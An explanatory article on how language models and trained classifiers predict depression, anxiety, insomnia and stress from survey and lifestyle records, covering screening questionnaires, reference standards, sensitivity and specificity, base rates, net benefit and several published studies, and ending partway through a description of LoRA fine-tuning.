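# Predicting depression, anxiety, insomnia and stress from questionnaire and lifestyle data with language models

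## What is being predicted, and how right and wrong are counted

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that responds to written instructions. Anyone can give a general-purpose model, one not built specifically for medicine, a person's answers about sleep, exercise, working hours and job strain, and ask whether that person is depressed, anxious or stressed, or has insomnia. The published accuracy figures for these predictions are hard to compare because researchers give the models different information and use different methods to decide who actually has each condition.

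### How a record becomes a prompt

An invented employee, a 41-year-old warehouse supervisor, works 52 hours a week, including two night shifts. She sleeps about five and a half hours, exercises once a week and has ten alcoholic drinks a week. She finds her job demanding and has little say over its pace. A survey platform stores these answers as a row of codes. A language model takes text as input, so someone has to convert the row into text, a step called serialization.

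The format of survey data can affect how accurately language models read it. In *Questionnaire meets LLM*, Nguyen, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025) gave models the same data in six formats and set them simple tasks, such as finding one respondent's answer or counting respondents. On answer look-up, accuracy was up to 8.8% higher with HTML, the markup of web pages, than with Turtle, a format for linked data. None of the tasks involved diagnosis, and a single person's record is much easier to read than a file of hundreds.

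For one person, plain sentences are a common choice. In *Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (2025), the researchers translated each of 27 coded answers back into words, added a little connecting text and joined the pieces into one sentence per person. The supervisor's record would come out roughly like this:

> A 41-year-old warehouse supervisor works 52 hours a week, including two night shifts, sleeps about five and a half hours, exercises once a week, has ten alcoholic drinks a week and reports high job demands with little control.

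An analyst then puts the sentence into a prompt, the written instruction given to the model. The prompt might read: "Using only the information below, decide whether this person currently has major depression. Give a yes-or-no label and a probability between 0 and 1." The model might return "no" and 0.30. This is a zero-shot prediction, meaning the prompt contains no solved examples and nobody has trained the model on the task.

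Real studies are stricter about the form of the answer. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, required a label, a probability and a short statement of evidence from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two of their four prompts contained no solved examples (zero-shot), and the others contained two or four. For their main results, they ignored the model's own label and counted every student with a probability of 0.5 or more as positive. In one prompt from *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), the model must instead give a total score from 0 to 24 on a depression questionnaire, in the form "Score: N".

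### What the conditions are

Whether "no" is the right answer for the supervisor depends on what counts as depression. Many clinicians use the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. Under its criteria, a diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms nearly every day for two weeks, and one of the five must be low mood or loss of interest. The other seven are changes in appetite or weight, disturbed sleep, restlessness or slowing, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, poor concentration, and thoughts of death. The symptoms must also cause marked distress or impair daily life. The clinician has to rule out other causes, such as a drug or an underactive thyroid, and check for past mania, which would point to bipolar disorder.

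Anxiety disorders include panic disorder and social anxiety, but the questionnaires in this field mostly target generalized anxiety disorder. That diagnosis requires excessive worry on more days than not for at least six months. The person must also find the worry hard to control and have at least three accompanying symptoms, such as muscle tension, irritability or poor sleep. The requirements about impairment and other causes apply here too.

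Insomnia disorder means trouble falling or staying asleep, or waking too early, at least three nights a week for three months, with consequences during the day. The person must also have enough opportunity to sleep. The supervisor's five and a half hours of sleep are therefore weak evidence of insomnia disorder. If she would sleep soundly on a free night, her problem is the shift schedule.

Unlike depression, anxiety and insomnia, stress has no corresponding diagnosis in the DSM-5. The manual includes disorders that follow stressful events, such as post-traumatic stress disorder, but none for feeling overloaded. Researchers measure stress as a state that everyone has to some degree, so a prediction that someone "is stressed" can only be checked against a score, not a clinical diagnosis.

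### The questionnaires and the yardstick

Four symptom questionnaires recur in this literature. Respondents fill them in themselves, usually in a few minutes.

| Questionnaire | Subject | Period | Range | Usual cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) | Depression | 2 weeks | 0–27 | 10 |
| GAD-7 (Generalized Anxiety Disorder scale) | Anxiety | 2 weeks | 0–21 | 10 |
| ISI (Insomnia Severity Index) | Insomnia | 2 weeks | 0–28 | 15, sometimes 10 |
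| PSS (Perceived Stress Scale, 10 items) | Stress | 1 month | 0–40 | None agreed |

The nine PHQ-9 items match the nine DSM-5 symptoms, and respondents rate each from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). Totals of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe symptoms (*Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product*, a 2025 study of US sleep centers). The GAD-7 works the same way with seven items. Short versions are common, but their totals can't be used interchangeably with those of the full versions. The four-item PSS, for example, runs only from 0 to 16. The PSS has no agreed cutoff, so studies that sort people into "high" and "low" stress choose their own.

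Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags at a given cutoff, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test does not flag. *Gender differences of the association between work-related stressors and mental health*, a 2025 survey of Chinese medical staff, cites 89% sensitivity and 82% specificity for detecting generalized anxiety disorder with a GAD-7 score of 10 or more. *No Thesis, No Future!*, a 2026 study of suicidal thoughts, quotes 84% sensitivity and 76% specificity for a two-item version of the ISI.

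The PHQ-9 has by far the best-established accuracy. Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, pooled individual data on 44,503 people from 100 studies. Measured against the kind of interview that trained clinicians conduct, a score of 10 or more had a sensitivity of 85% (95% confidence interval 79 to 89) and a specificity of 85% (82 to 87). Specificity was higher, at 89%, among people with no existing diagnosis or treatment, the group for whom screening is intended. A language model that uses data on sleep and overtime should be judged against this accuracy, which the PHQ-9 achieves with nine questions and no computer.

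### Three tasks that look alike

Suppose the supervisor has filled in the PHQ-9 and an employer pastes her nine answers into a chatbot. To tell whether they total 10 or more, the chatbot only has to add them up, which a spreadsheet would do more cheaply and without mistakes. Any study that gives a model the symptom answers and then checks it against the score from those same answers therefore measures very little besides the model's ability to add.

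Inferring a condition from lifestyle and work data is a real prediction, because long working hours and short sleep are related to depression without defining it. The Chinese survey of medical staff recorded typical inputs: exercise, sitting time, drinking, smoking, weekly hours, night shifts and workload. Symptoms can easily be included in such data by mistake. Only 17 of the 57 questions in Japan's Brief Job Stress Questionnaire cover job stressors. Another 29 cover psychological and physical stress reactions, according to *Effects of irritable bowel syndrome and related cognitive-behavioral and occupational stress factors*, a 2026 study of Japanese workers. A model given all 57 answers would therefore receive symptoms as inputs. The study used only the parts on workload, control and support.

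The student study by Yang and colleagues falls between these two tasks. The researchers withheld every depression item and predicted a depression score from anxiety and other psychological scales. The anxiety scale alone had a correlation of 0.60 with the depression scale. A conventional statistical model given only age and sex did barely better than guessing. Results like these show how well one set of symptoms predicts another, but they are a poor guide to how well a model could predict from the supervisor's working hours.

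Judging free text or speech is a separate task, since the person may describe the symptoms directly. In *Leveraging large language models for automated depression screening*, Teferra, Perivolaris and colleagues (2025) had seven models read 100 interview transcripts and estimate each answer on the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the seven, matched the exact 0-to-3 answer 48.9% of the time, and 75.9% when the researchers reduced the answers to two categories. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Anxiety, Depression, and Stress Detection* (2025) prompts models to rate a piece of text with only a 0 or 1, or with a severity from 0 to 3.

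Text studies have a version of the addition problem too. If an interviewer has gone through the depression symptoms one by one, the transcript contains the answers that determined the person's score. *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025) raises this objection. High accuracy on such transcripts is weak evidence that a model can predict depression from ordinary conversation, and even weaker evidence that it can do so from a record of sleep and overtime.

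### What the answer is checked against

Researchers check predictions against a reference standard. The strongest in common use is a semistructured diagnostic interview, in which a trained clinician follows a guide but can rephrase, probe and use judgment. In a fully structured interview, the questions are fixed, so staff without clinical training can read them out. A recorded diagnosis from medical files is cheaper than either interview, but ill people who never saw a doctor are counted as healthy. A questionnaire score above a cutoff is the cheapest standard.

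The choice of interview can change a result more than a better model would. When Negeri and colleagues compared the PHQ-9 with fully structured interviews, its sensitivity at the same cutoff was 64% instead of 85%. With the MINI, a brief interview designed to include too many people rather than too few, it was 74%. Their explanation is that the lay interviews diagnose many people who are not depressed, and the PHQ-9 then appears to miss them.

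A questionnaire score is weaker evidence than an interview because nobody asks follow-up questions. Suppose the supervisor reports poor sleep, tiredness and poor concentration nearly every day, and a changed appetite on more than half the days. Her score is 3 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 11, which is above the cutoff. But she reports no low mood or loss of interest, so she cannot have major depression under the DSM-5 rule. A clinician would also ask about the night shifts.

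Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2020), in *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence*, compared questionnaire scores with semistructured interviews across 44 studies with 9,242 participants. They found that 24.6% of participants scored 10 or more, while the interviews found major depression in 12.1%. They compare counting everyone who scores 10 or more as depressed to counting every positive mammogram as breast cancer. Raising the cutoff to 14 made the average percentages similar, but in a new study the two figures could still be expected to differ by up to about 14 percentage points in either direction.

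Some reference standards are weaker still. No one in the study reported in *Exploring The Potential of Large Language Models for Assisting with Mental Health* (Roy, Surana and colleagues, 2025) had a diagnosis. GPT-4o marked depression symptoms in social-media posts, clinicians picked out the markings they agreed with, and other models then had to match those. GPT-4o mini scored 94% accuracy, which measures its agreement with a closely related model on cases where clinicians had already agreed with that model.

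### Counting right and wrong

The basic count sorts people into four groups by whether they have the condition and whether they were predicted to have it. The table applies the PHQ-9's pooled accuracy to 1,000 people, 120 of whom have major depression. That is close to the share diagnosed by interview in the studies Levis and colleagues pooled.

| | Depressed by interview | Not depressed by interview |
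|---|---|---|
| Flagged (10 or more) | 102 | 132 |
| Cleared (below 10) | 18 | 748 |

Sensitivity is 102 out of 120 and specificity is 748 out of 880, both 85%. The flagged column adds up to 234 people, almost twice the number who are ill, and this excess accounts for most of the overcount in the prevalence figures. The 18 people in the lower left have the condition but get a result indicating that they probably do not, so they may not seek help. The reliability of a "cleared" result also depends on the base rate, the share of the group that is ill.

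Overall accuracy, the figure that headlines prefer, is also 85% here. A program that cleared all 1,000 people without reading anything would score 88%.

Raising the cutoff score lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. On the PHQ-9, moving it from 5 to 15 changes sensitivity from 98% to 52% and specificity from 53% to 96%. The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance across all cutoffs. It is the chance that a test ranks a randomly chosen ill person above a randomly chosen well one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The PHQ-9 has an AUC of 0.90 when compared with semistructured interviews.

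A good AUC does not guarantee a useful decision. Yang and colleagues also tested XGBoost, a conventional program that combines many small decision trees, on 2,186 students and got an AUC of 0.846. With a probability cutoff of 0.5, it found only 31.6% of the students with high depression scores. Lowering the cutoff to 0.174, without changing the model or its ranking of the students, raised this to 87.1% but reduced specificity from 97.9% to 62.2%.

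A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 30 of every 100 people to whom it gives a probability of 0.30 are ill. In the same test, logistic regression, a standard statistical method, ranked students almost exactly as well as XGBoost, with an AUC of 0.844. But its predicted risks were off by 20 percentage points on average, mostly too high, compared with 4.5 points for XGBoost. A language model writes its probability as text, with no guarantee that the number matches a real frequency. Yang and colleagues advise treating such numbers as scores until someone has calibrated them on separate data.

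When a model predicts a score, researchers usually report the mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and actual scores in points of the scale. *Metaheuristic-optimized cross-modal attention networks for multimodal mental health assessment in college students*, a 2026 study of a purpose-built network, reports an error of 1.87 points on the PHQ-9, which runs from 0 to 27. An error of about that size can still put someone on the wrong side of the cutoff. If the model predicts 9 for the supervisor, whose actual score is 11, it is off by only two points but places her below the cutoff. In a group where most people score low, a model can also keep its average error down by predicting a low score for everybody, but its largest errors will then be for the people who are most ill.

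## What a negative result is worth: the arithmetic of missed cases

Suppose the supervisor's employer has 1,000 staff, 100 of them with major depression, and runs everyone's answers about sleep, exercise and working hours through a language model. Suppose also that this lifestyle model has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 85%. These two figures are illustrative, and only tests against real diagnoses can supply the true ones.

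### One thousand employees

The model flags 60 of the 100 depressed employees and misses the other 40. Of the 900 who are well, it clears 765 and wrongly flags 135. Of the 805 people who get a negative result, 765 (95%) are well. This share is the negative predictive value. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are depressed, which is 60 out of 195, or about 31%.

90% of the staff were well to begin with, so a negative predictive value of 95% means that a negative result raises an employee's chance of being well by five percentage points. The risk of depression falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20. That is informative, but it comes nowhere near ruling depression out, and the model missed 40 of the 100 employees who had it.

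The model's overall accuracy is 82.5% and the PHQ-9's is 85%, but a program that called everyone well would score 90%. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the rarer a condition is, the easier it is to beat a model's accuracy this way. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which test to use, since it ranks a program that detects no cases above the best-tested questionnaire in the field.

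The table repeats the count for both tests, and then for a workforce in which 20% are depressed.

| Share depressed | Test | Found | Missed | False alarms | Correctly cleared | Negative predictive value | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Lifestyle model | 60 | 40 | 135 | 765 | 95.0% | 30.8% |
| 10% | PHQ-9 | 85 | 15 | 135 | 765 | 98.1% | 38.6% |
| 20% | Lifestyle model | 120 | 80 | 120 | 680 | 89.5% | 50.0% |
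| 20% | PHQ-9 | 170 | 30 | 120 | 680 | 95.8% | 58.6% |

In the second workforce, 80 of the 760 people with a negative result from the lifestyle model are depressed, or 10.5%. They are slightly more likely to be depressed than an untested employee in the first workforce. Readers can therefore learn very little about the test from a negative predictive value quoted without the base rate.

### Base rates and likelihood ratios

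Published base rates depend on the population and on what counts as depression. *Interpersonal vs. supportive group psychotherapy for depression attributed to work stress*, a trial protocol, cites a 12-month rate of major depression of 7.6% among employees. In *US Workers' Self-Reported Mental Health Outcomes by Industry and Occupation*, 14.2% of workers reported ever being diagnosed with depression, which includes people who have since recovered. Brody and Hughes (2025), in *Depression Prevalence in Adolescents and Adults*, found that 13.1% of Americans aged 12 and over scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 between 2021 and 2023. The share ranged from 7.4% in the highest income group to 22.1% below the poverty line. Such scores overcount depression compared with interviews, so 10% is a reasonable round figure for a workforce, but estimates should account for the threefold gap between income groups.

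Likelihood ratios let us redo the calculation for any group without a new table. The negative likelihood ratio is the share of ill people who get a negative result divided by the share of well people who do. *Questioning the "SPIN and SNOUT" rule in clinical testing* gives the formula as (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. A ratio of 1 would mean that a negative result doesn't change the probability of illness. The ratio is 0.40 / 0.85, or 0.47, for the lifestyle model and 0.15 / 0.85, or 0.18, for the PHQ-9.

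Multiplying the base-rate odds by the ratio gives the odds after a negative result, which can then be converted back to a probability. A base rate of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying by 0.47 gives 0.052, a probability of about 5%. If Brody and Hughes's two income groups are taken at face value, a "no" from the lifestyle model would leave someone in the highest group with a 3.6% risk and someone below the poverty line with a 12% risk. Bringing a person's estimated risk down from 20% to 2% would take a ratio of about 0.08, which requires a sensitivity of 93% at the same specificity of 85%.

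The shortcut assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in every group, which is only roughly true. Negeri and colleagues found that the PHQ-9's specificity was typically 3 percentage points higher for men than for women, and 5 percentage points higher for people aged 60 or over than for younger people.

### Why weak predictors miss the worst cases

A sensitivity of 60% may be too high an estimate for a model that uses only lifestyle data, partly because such data is weak evidence.

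Suppose an analyst combines sleep, exercise, drinking and working hours into one lifestyle score, on which higher means worse, and wants to predict each person's symptom score. Let both scores follow the normal bell curve, and measure them in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the average. Let their correlation be 0.4, weaker than the 0.60 between anxiety and depression scales in the student data of Yang and colleagues. The best single guess at a person's symptoms, meaning the one with the smallest average squared error, is then:

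> predicted symptoms = 0.4 × lifestyle score

Someone whose lifestyle score is two standard deviations worse than average gets a predicted symptom score only 0.8 standard deviations above average. The predictions have 40% of the spread of the real scores. This narrower spread is correct, because stretching the predictions to match the real scores' spread would make them less accurate on average.

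If the cutoff for depression marks the 10% of people with the most symptoms, it is 1.28 standard deviations above average. For a prediction to reach 1.28, the lifestyle score has to reach 1.28 / 0.4 = 3.2. Fewer than 1 person in 1,000 scores that high. The employer would flag one employee at most, and nearly all of the 100 depressed staff would get a negative result.

The error also grows with severity. People with a given level of symptoms have, on average, a lifestyle score only 0.4 times as extreme, and the formula then multiplies that score by 0.4 again. Their predicted symptoms are therefore, on average, 16% as far from the mean as their real ones. Suppose the average PHQ-9 score in the company is 4. An employee who scores 20, where the severe range begins, is 16 points above average, but the typical prediction for someone with that score is 4 + 0.16 × 16, or about 6.6, which is in the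 mild range. Real PHQ-9 scores cluster near zero instead of following a bell curve, so the exact numbers would differ, but the predictions would still shrink toward the average.

Language models do not apply this formula and may not compress by the ideal amount, but they do compress. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) found that six current models narrowed the spread of life-satisfaction scores by 24% to 60%, and that conventional regression also narrowed it. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), a random forest, a conventional program that averages many decision trees, compressed survey answers more than the language models did. Switching to a different kind of program will therefore not remove the problem, though better evidence about the person would reduce it.

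### Lowering the threshold

The analyst can do much better with the same lifestyle score by estimating the probability that each person is above the cutoff. At a lifestyle score of 3.2, that probability is exactly 50%, because the predicted score equals the cutoff and the real score is as likely to be above it as below. Flagging people whose predicted score reaches the cutoff therefore means flagging only those who are at least 50% likely to be depressed, which hardly anyone is when the evidence is weak.

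The employer can set a threshold below 50%. The table shows the results for the 1,000 employees at lower thresholds, still with a correlation of 0.4.

| Flag everyone with a probability of at least | People flagged | Depressed people found (of 100) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |
| 20% | 101 | 27 | 74 |
| 10% | 395 | 68 | 327 |
| 5% | 714 | 91 | 623 |

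Lowering the threshold to 10% raises sensitivity from almost zero to 68%, but the employer must then follow up on nearly four in ten employees, most of whom are well. The PHQ-9 would find more depressed people with fewer than half as many false alarms. Changing the threshold also doesn't change how employees are ranked, so it can't make the predictor better at separating depressed employees from well ones. At a threshold that gives 85% specificity, this predictor would find only about 40 of the 100 depressed employees, compared with the 60 assumed for the lifestyle model.

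The fix also depends on calibration. If a model gives a risk of 5% for people whose real risk is 15%, a 10% threshold will miss them all.

### How costs set the threshold

The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss an ill person than to raise a false alarm. Let B be the benefit of flagging someone who is depressed, compared with missing them, and let H be the harm of flagging someone who is well. For a person with probability p of depression, flagging does more good than harm on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. The break-even point is the threshold:

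> threshold = H / (H + B)

If finding a case is worth nine false alarms, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If it is worth 19, the threshold is 5%. A threshold of 50% is right only if a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad.

*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) works this out for ADNEX, a statistical model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumor is cancerous. It starts from estimates that 95% of patients with a missed cancer die or suffer severe complications, compared with 15% of those with a detected cancer and 5% of those who have unnecessary surgery. B is then 95 − 15 = 80 and H is 5, which gives a threshold of about 6%. Nobody has equally clear numbers for depression at work, and the harm of a false alarm depends heavily on what follows. A short, confidential talk with a nurse does the employee little harm,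 but a note in a personnel file could do a great deal. Wynants and colleagues also note that where waiting lists are long, false alarms delay treatment for people who are ill.

Researchers often avoid the question by choosing whichever cutoff gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Negeri and colleagues report that cutoff for the PHQ-9 as a reference point, but say there is no clinical reason to choose one this way. Choosing it from a study's own data can also make the test look more accurate than it is. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) drew thousands of simulated studies from the same pool of 44,503 people and picked the best cutoff for each. The cutoffs varied, and the studies overestimated the questionnaire's accuracy, though the overestimate of sensitivity was smaller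 in larger samples. They also cite a review of 172 real accuracy studies in which the median sample had 194 people, with about 20 cases of depression.

### Net benefit

Once the threshold is fixed, a single number can compare tests. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, define net benefit as follows, where N is the number of people tested and t is the threshold:

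> net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

The last factor sets how much each false alarm counts against each case found. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so nine false alarms offset one case found. The lifestyle model with 60% sensitivity and 85% specificity scores 0.060 − 0.135 / 9 = 0.045, which is equivalent to finding 45 depressed employees per 1,000 with no false alarms. The PHQ-9 scores 0.085 − 0.015 = 0.070.

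Flagging nobody and flagging everybody require no test, so they serve as baselines. Flagging nobody always scores 0. Flagging everybody scores 0.100 − 0.900 / 9, which is also 0 here because the threshold equals the base rate. By this measure, the lifestyle model is better than doing nothing, and the PHQ-9 is considerably better than the lifestyle model.

That conclusion holds only for some thresholds. Above about 31%, the lifestyle model does worse than flagging nobody, since only 31% of the people it flags are ill. Below about 5%, it does worse than flagging everybody, since 5% of the people it clears are ill. An employer who would accept 20 false alarms to find one case would do better to offer everyone an interview than to use the model. Vickers and colleagues show the same effect with an imaginary blood marker for prostate cancer. The marker detects 22 of 25 serious cancers and spares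 25 men a needless biopsy, yet at a 10% threshold its net benefit is slightly lower than that of giving every man a biopsy, 16.4% against 16.7%.

The formula also explains why the lifestyle model did poorly on accuracy. At a threshold of 50% the exchange rate is 1, and the model's net benefit is 0.060 − 0.135 = −0.075. Its accuracy is lower than that of calling everyone well by exactly the same amount, 7.5 percentage points. Comparing tests by accuracy assumes that missing a depressed person is no worse than bothering a healthy one. Van Calster and colleagues found that accuracy can even fall when a model improves. ADNEX had underestimated the risk of cancer in 894 women, and when they corrected its probabilities, its accuracy at a 10% threshold went down.

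Net benefit is calculated as if everyone flagged goes on to an assessment, and as if a person whose depression is missed is no worse off than without the test. If a false "no" persuades a depressed person not to see a doctor, the real benefit is smaller than the calculated one, and only trials can show how often that happens.

### What "no sign of depression" leaves out

The model answered "no" for the supervisor and gave her a 0.30 probability of depression. If that probability is well calibrated, she is three times as likely to be depressed as the average employee at a company with a 10% base rate. The "no" follows only if the threshold is above 30%. At a threshold of 10%, the same probability would have led to a recommendation that she talk to someone.

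A bare "no sign of depression" hides this choice from the supervisor. She cannot tell what risk the model assigned to her or how many false alarms someone would accept to avoid one missed case, and quite possibly nobody considered that question. The wording also suggests that someone looked for signs, when the record contained nothing about her mood or loss of interest. Wynants and colleagues argue that a calibrated probability is often more useful than a label because it lets people apply their own thresholds. If the supervisor knew that her risk was about 30%, compared with 10% for her colleagues, she might well decide to fill in the nine-question PHQ-9.

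## Models trained on survey and lifestyle records

The employer's lifestyle model is hypothetical, and its accuracy figure is made up. Researchers get real figures by training models on labelled records, which show who had the condition. A model trained on thousands of these records has a large advantage over a chatbot given one employee's answers and no examples, so the trained model's accuracy is a rough guide to how much the answers can reveal.

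### A stress survey and later sick leave

Japanese law requires larger employers to survey their staff about stress every year. *Predicting mental health–related sick leave using stress check data* (Inoue, Nagata and colleagues, 2026) used these surveys from 14 companies in one machinery group to predict which employees would miss at least a month of work for mental health reasons within the following year. Doctors determined the reason for each absence. The researchers built the model on 87,138 yearly records from 2020 to 2023, which included 695 employees who went on leave. They tested it on the 2024 surveys of 22,158 employees, 57 of whom went on leave.

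The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted answers and converts the sum into a probability. The researchers selected seven inputs from 17 survey scales plus age, sex and occupation: three symptom scales (anxiety, depression and sleep disturbance), age, job control, suitability for the job and support from coworkers. Each extra point of sleep disturbance raises the odds of leave by about 16%, and each extra point of anxiety raises them by 14%. A one-point loss of job control raises the odds by 5%, and each point of poorer suitability for the job raises them by 24%. The researchers dropped the amount of work from the final model, and exercise, alcohol and hours of sleep were not among the candidate inputs. Inoue and colleagues report no version without the symptom scales, so their results don't show how well answers about work alone would predict leave.

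The AUC was 0.708 on the records from 2020 to 2023 and 0.819 on those from 2024. If scores follow a bell curve, the imaginary model with 60% sensitivity and 85% specificity would have an AUC of about 0.82, and the lifestyle score with a correlation of 0.4 would have an AUC of about 0.72. The increase in 2024 is unusual because models usually do worse on new data. The 2024 figure is imprecise because it is based on only 57 absences (95% confidence interval 0.762 to 0.875). The share of staff who went on leave was also only a third of the earlier share, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

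Inoue and colleagues compare their model with the official rule that classifies employees as highly stressed or not, for which they give an AUC of 0.628. That seems too low for 2024. The AUC of a yes/no rule is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, and their own 2024 figures for the rule, 50.9% and 89.3%, average to 0.70. The model still ranks employees better, but its lead is smaller than the published comparison implies. Here are the 2024 results as numbers of people:

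| Method | Found (of 57) | Missed | False alarms | Share of flagged people who went on leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, flagging a risk of 0.8% or more | 47 | 10 | About 6,450 | 0.7% |
| Model, flagging a risk of 2.3% or more | 11 | 46 | About 840 | 1.3% |
| Official high-stress rule | 29 | 28 | 2,372 | 1.2% |

At the lower cutoff, the model correctly flags 18 more people who go on leave than the official rule does, but it also raises about 4,100 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to the people it flags, since more than 99% of them will not go on leave.

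The paper also cites a Brier score as evidence of accuracy. This score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so 0 is perfect. The score for 2024 is 0.0026, but leave was so rare that giving every employee the same risk of 0.26% would also have scored 0.0026.

### Symptoms among the inputs

In *Use of machine learning to identify risk factors for insomnia*, Huang and Huang (2023) got a higher AUC, 0.87, from a much wider range of inputs. They used a US national health survey that combines questionnaires with physical examinations and laboratory tests. From 684 variables on 7,929 adults, they kept the 64 most strongly related to sleep problems and trained XGBoost on them. On the 20% of participants held back for testing, the model's sensitivity and specificity were both about 77%.

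The strongest input was the PHQ-9 depression score, which accounted for 31.1% of the model's predictions by the authors' measure. Age came next at 7.5%, followed by a doctor's advice to exercise, then weight and waist size. One of the nine PHQ-9 questions is about trouble sleeping, so the model was predicting sleep trouble partly from an answer about sleep trouble. Its AUC is therefore a poor guide to how well diet, exercise and alcohol would predict sleep trouble without the depression questionnaire.

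The reference standard was also weak. The researchers describe the outcome in the abstract as a physician's diagnosis of insomnia, but they counted anyone who had ever told a health professional about trouble sleeping. This definition would include someone who mentioned a bad month ten years ago and miss the supervisor if she has never told a doctor about her broken sleep.

The overlap is even closer in the workplace risk index that Khan, Rehman and colleagues (2026) present in *Calibrated Deep-Learning Risk Indexing and Latent Behavioural Profiling*. They trained a combination of neural networks on a survey of 1,259 people, mostly in the technology industry, and converted its probabilities into a score from 0 to 100. On about 250 respondents held back for testing, the AUC was 0.885. A random forest reached 0.882, so the combined networks hardly improved the ranking.

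The index depends heavily on one question, which asks whether any mental health condition the respondent has interferes with work. Disrupting the answers to this question lowered the AUC of the model being examined from 0.844 to 0.657. The outcome combined reported diagnosis, treatment, seeking help and need for support, and people who say that a condition interferes with their work are naturally more likely to have a diagnosis or treatment. The evidence on a separate stress score is contradictory. Removing it lowered the AUC by 0.114 in one analysis, but disrupting it in another changed the AUC by only 0.001.

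In *Development of an artificial intelligence model to estimate psychiatrist-assessed mental health–related presenteeism*, Doki, Hirokawa and colleagues (2026) asked 117 Japanese office workers to record video answers to "How are you feeling today?" over ten working days. Presenteeism means being at work but performing poorly because of ill health. Two psychiatrists rated each clip as good, caution or risk, using the video and the worker's own reports of sleep, mood and performance. The researchers then tried to reproduce these ratings with a conventional program that used facial expressions, voice, head movement and what the person said, but no questionnaire answers.

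The model agreed with the psychiatrists on 72.2% of clips. It detected 77.2% of the "good" clips, 58.4% of the "caution" clips and 66.1% of the "risk" clips, so it missed about a third of the cases in which the psychiatrists saw a clear effect on work. About three-quarters of the clips were "good", so a program that always answered "good" would have been right about as often. The researchers could use only 795 of the 1,631 recordings, mostly because of problems with sound, camera position or the extracted measurements. These results come from faces, voices and spoken answers, so they don't show what can be learned from records of sleep and overtime.

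### Accuracy in a different workplace

An AUC from one random split of the data can be high by chance. Khan and colleagues obtained 0.885 from a single split, but the average across five different splits was 0.809, with individual results ranging from 0.734 to 0.844. In their subgroup analysis, the AUC also differed by country, at 0.903 for Germany and 0.734 for Canada.

A harder test is to apply a finished model to people from another source. Khan and colleagues tested their model on a public dataset about employee burnout, after matching questions on similar subjects as well as they could. The AUC dropped to 0.642. The predicted probabilities also became unreliable, as their average gap from the observed frequencies grew from 2.2 to 12.8 percentage points.

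The paper's abstract instead highlights an AUC of 0.941 on the burnout data, which the model reached after the researchers retrained it on labelled records from that dataset. A model trained only on the burnout records reached 0.932, so the original survey added just 0.009. The burnout records also include a mental fatigue score, which is nearly a measure of burnout itself. An employer with no labelled records of its own could not retrain the model this way, and without retraining the AUC was 0.642.

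### From table rows to a trained language model

A language model can also learn from labelled records. In *MDD-LLM*, Sha, Pan and colleagues (2025) used records from 274,348 participants in UK Biobank, a long-running study of British volunteers who joined between the ages of 40 and 69. The researchers counted 12,715 participants as having major depression, based on a recorded diagnosis or the participants' own reports. They used two versions of Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model that Meta released in 2024. The smaller has 8 billion weights, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output, and the larger has 70 billion.

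The researchers first turned each row of data into text using fixed sentences. One example describes a 60-year-old woman who sometimes has trouble sleeping, sleeps six hours, drinks alcohol three times a week, has never harmed herself and works 38 hours a week. It also gives her income, education and cholesterol readings. In the training file, this description is paired with an instruction to say whether she has major depression and the correct answer, "Yes". The researchers also tried a bare list of names and values, and descriptions that ChatGPT wrote from the data. The list gave the worst results, while the fixed sentences did about as well as ChatGPT's descriptions and cost less to produce.

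Fine-tuning then shows the model many such records with their answers. For each record, the training program calculates a loss:

> loss = −log(probability the model gave to the right answer)

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 for this woman, the loss is 1.20. Raising the probability to 0.60 cuts the loss to 0.51. The program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, then repeats this across the training records. The model learns how strongly each kind of answer goes with depression in this dataset, though it gets no additional information about the woman.

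Adjusting all 70 billion weights would be expensive, so Sha and colleagues used a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It leaves each original table of weights, W, unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner tables, A and B:

> new weights = W + (α / r) × B × A

Here r is the width of the thin tables and α sets the size of the adjustment. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. With r = 8, as in this study, A and B together contain only 64,000.

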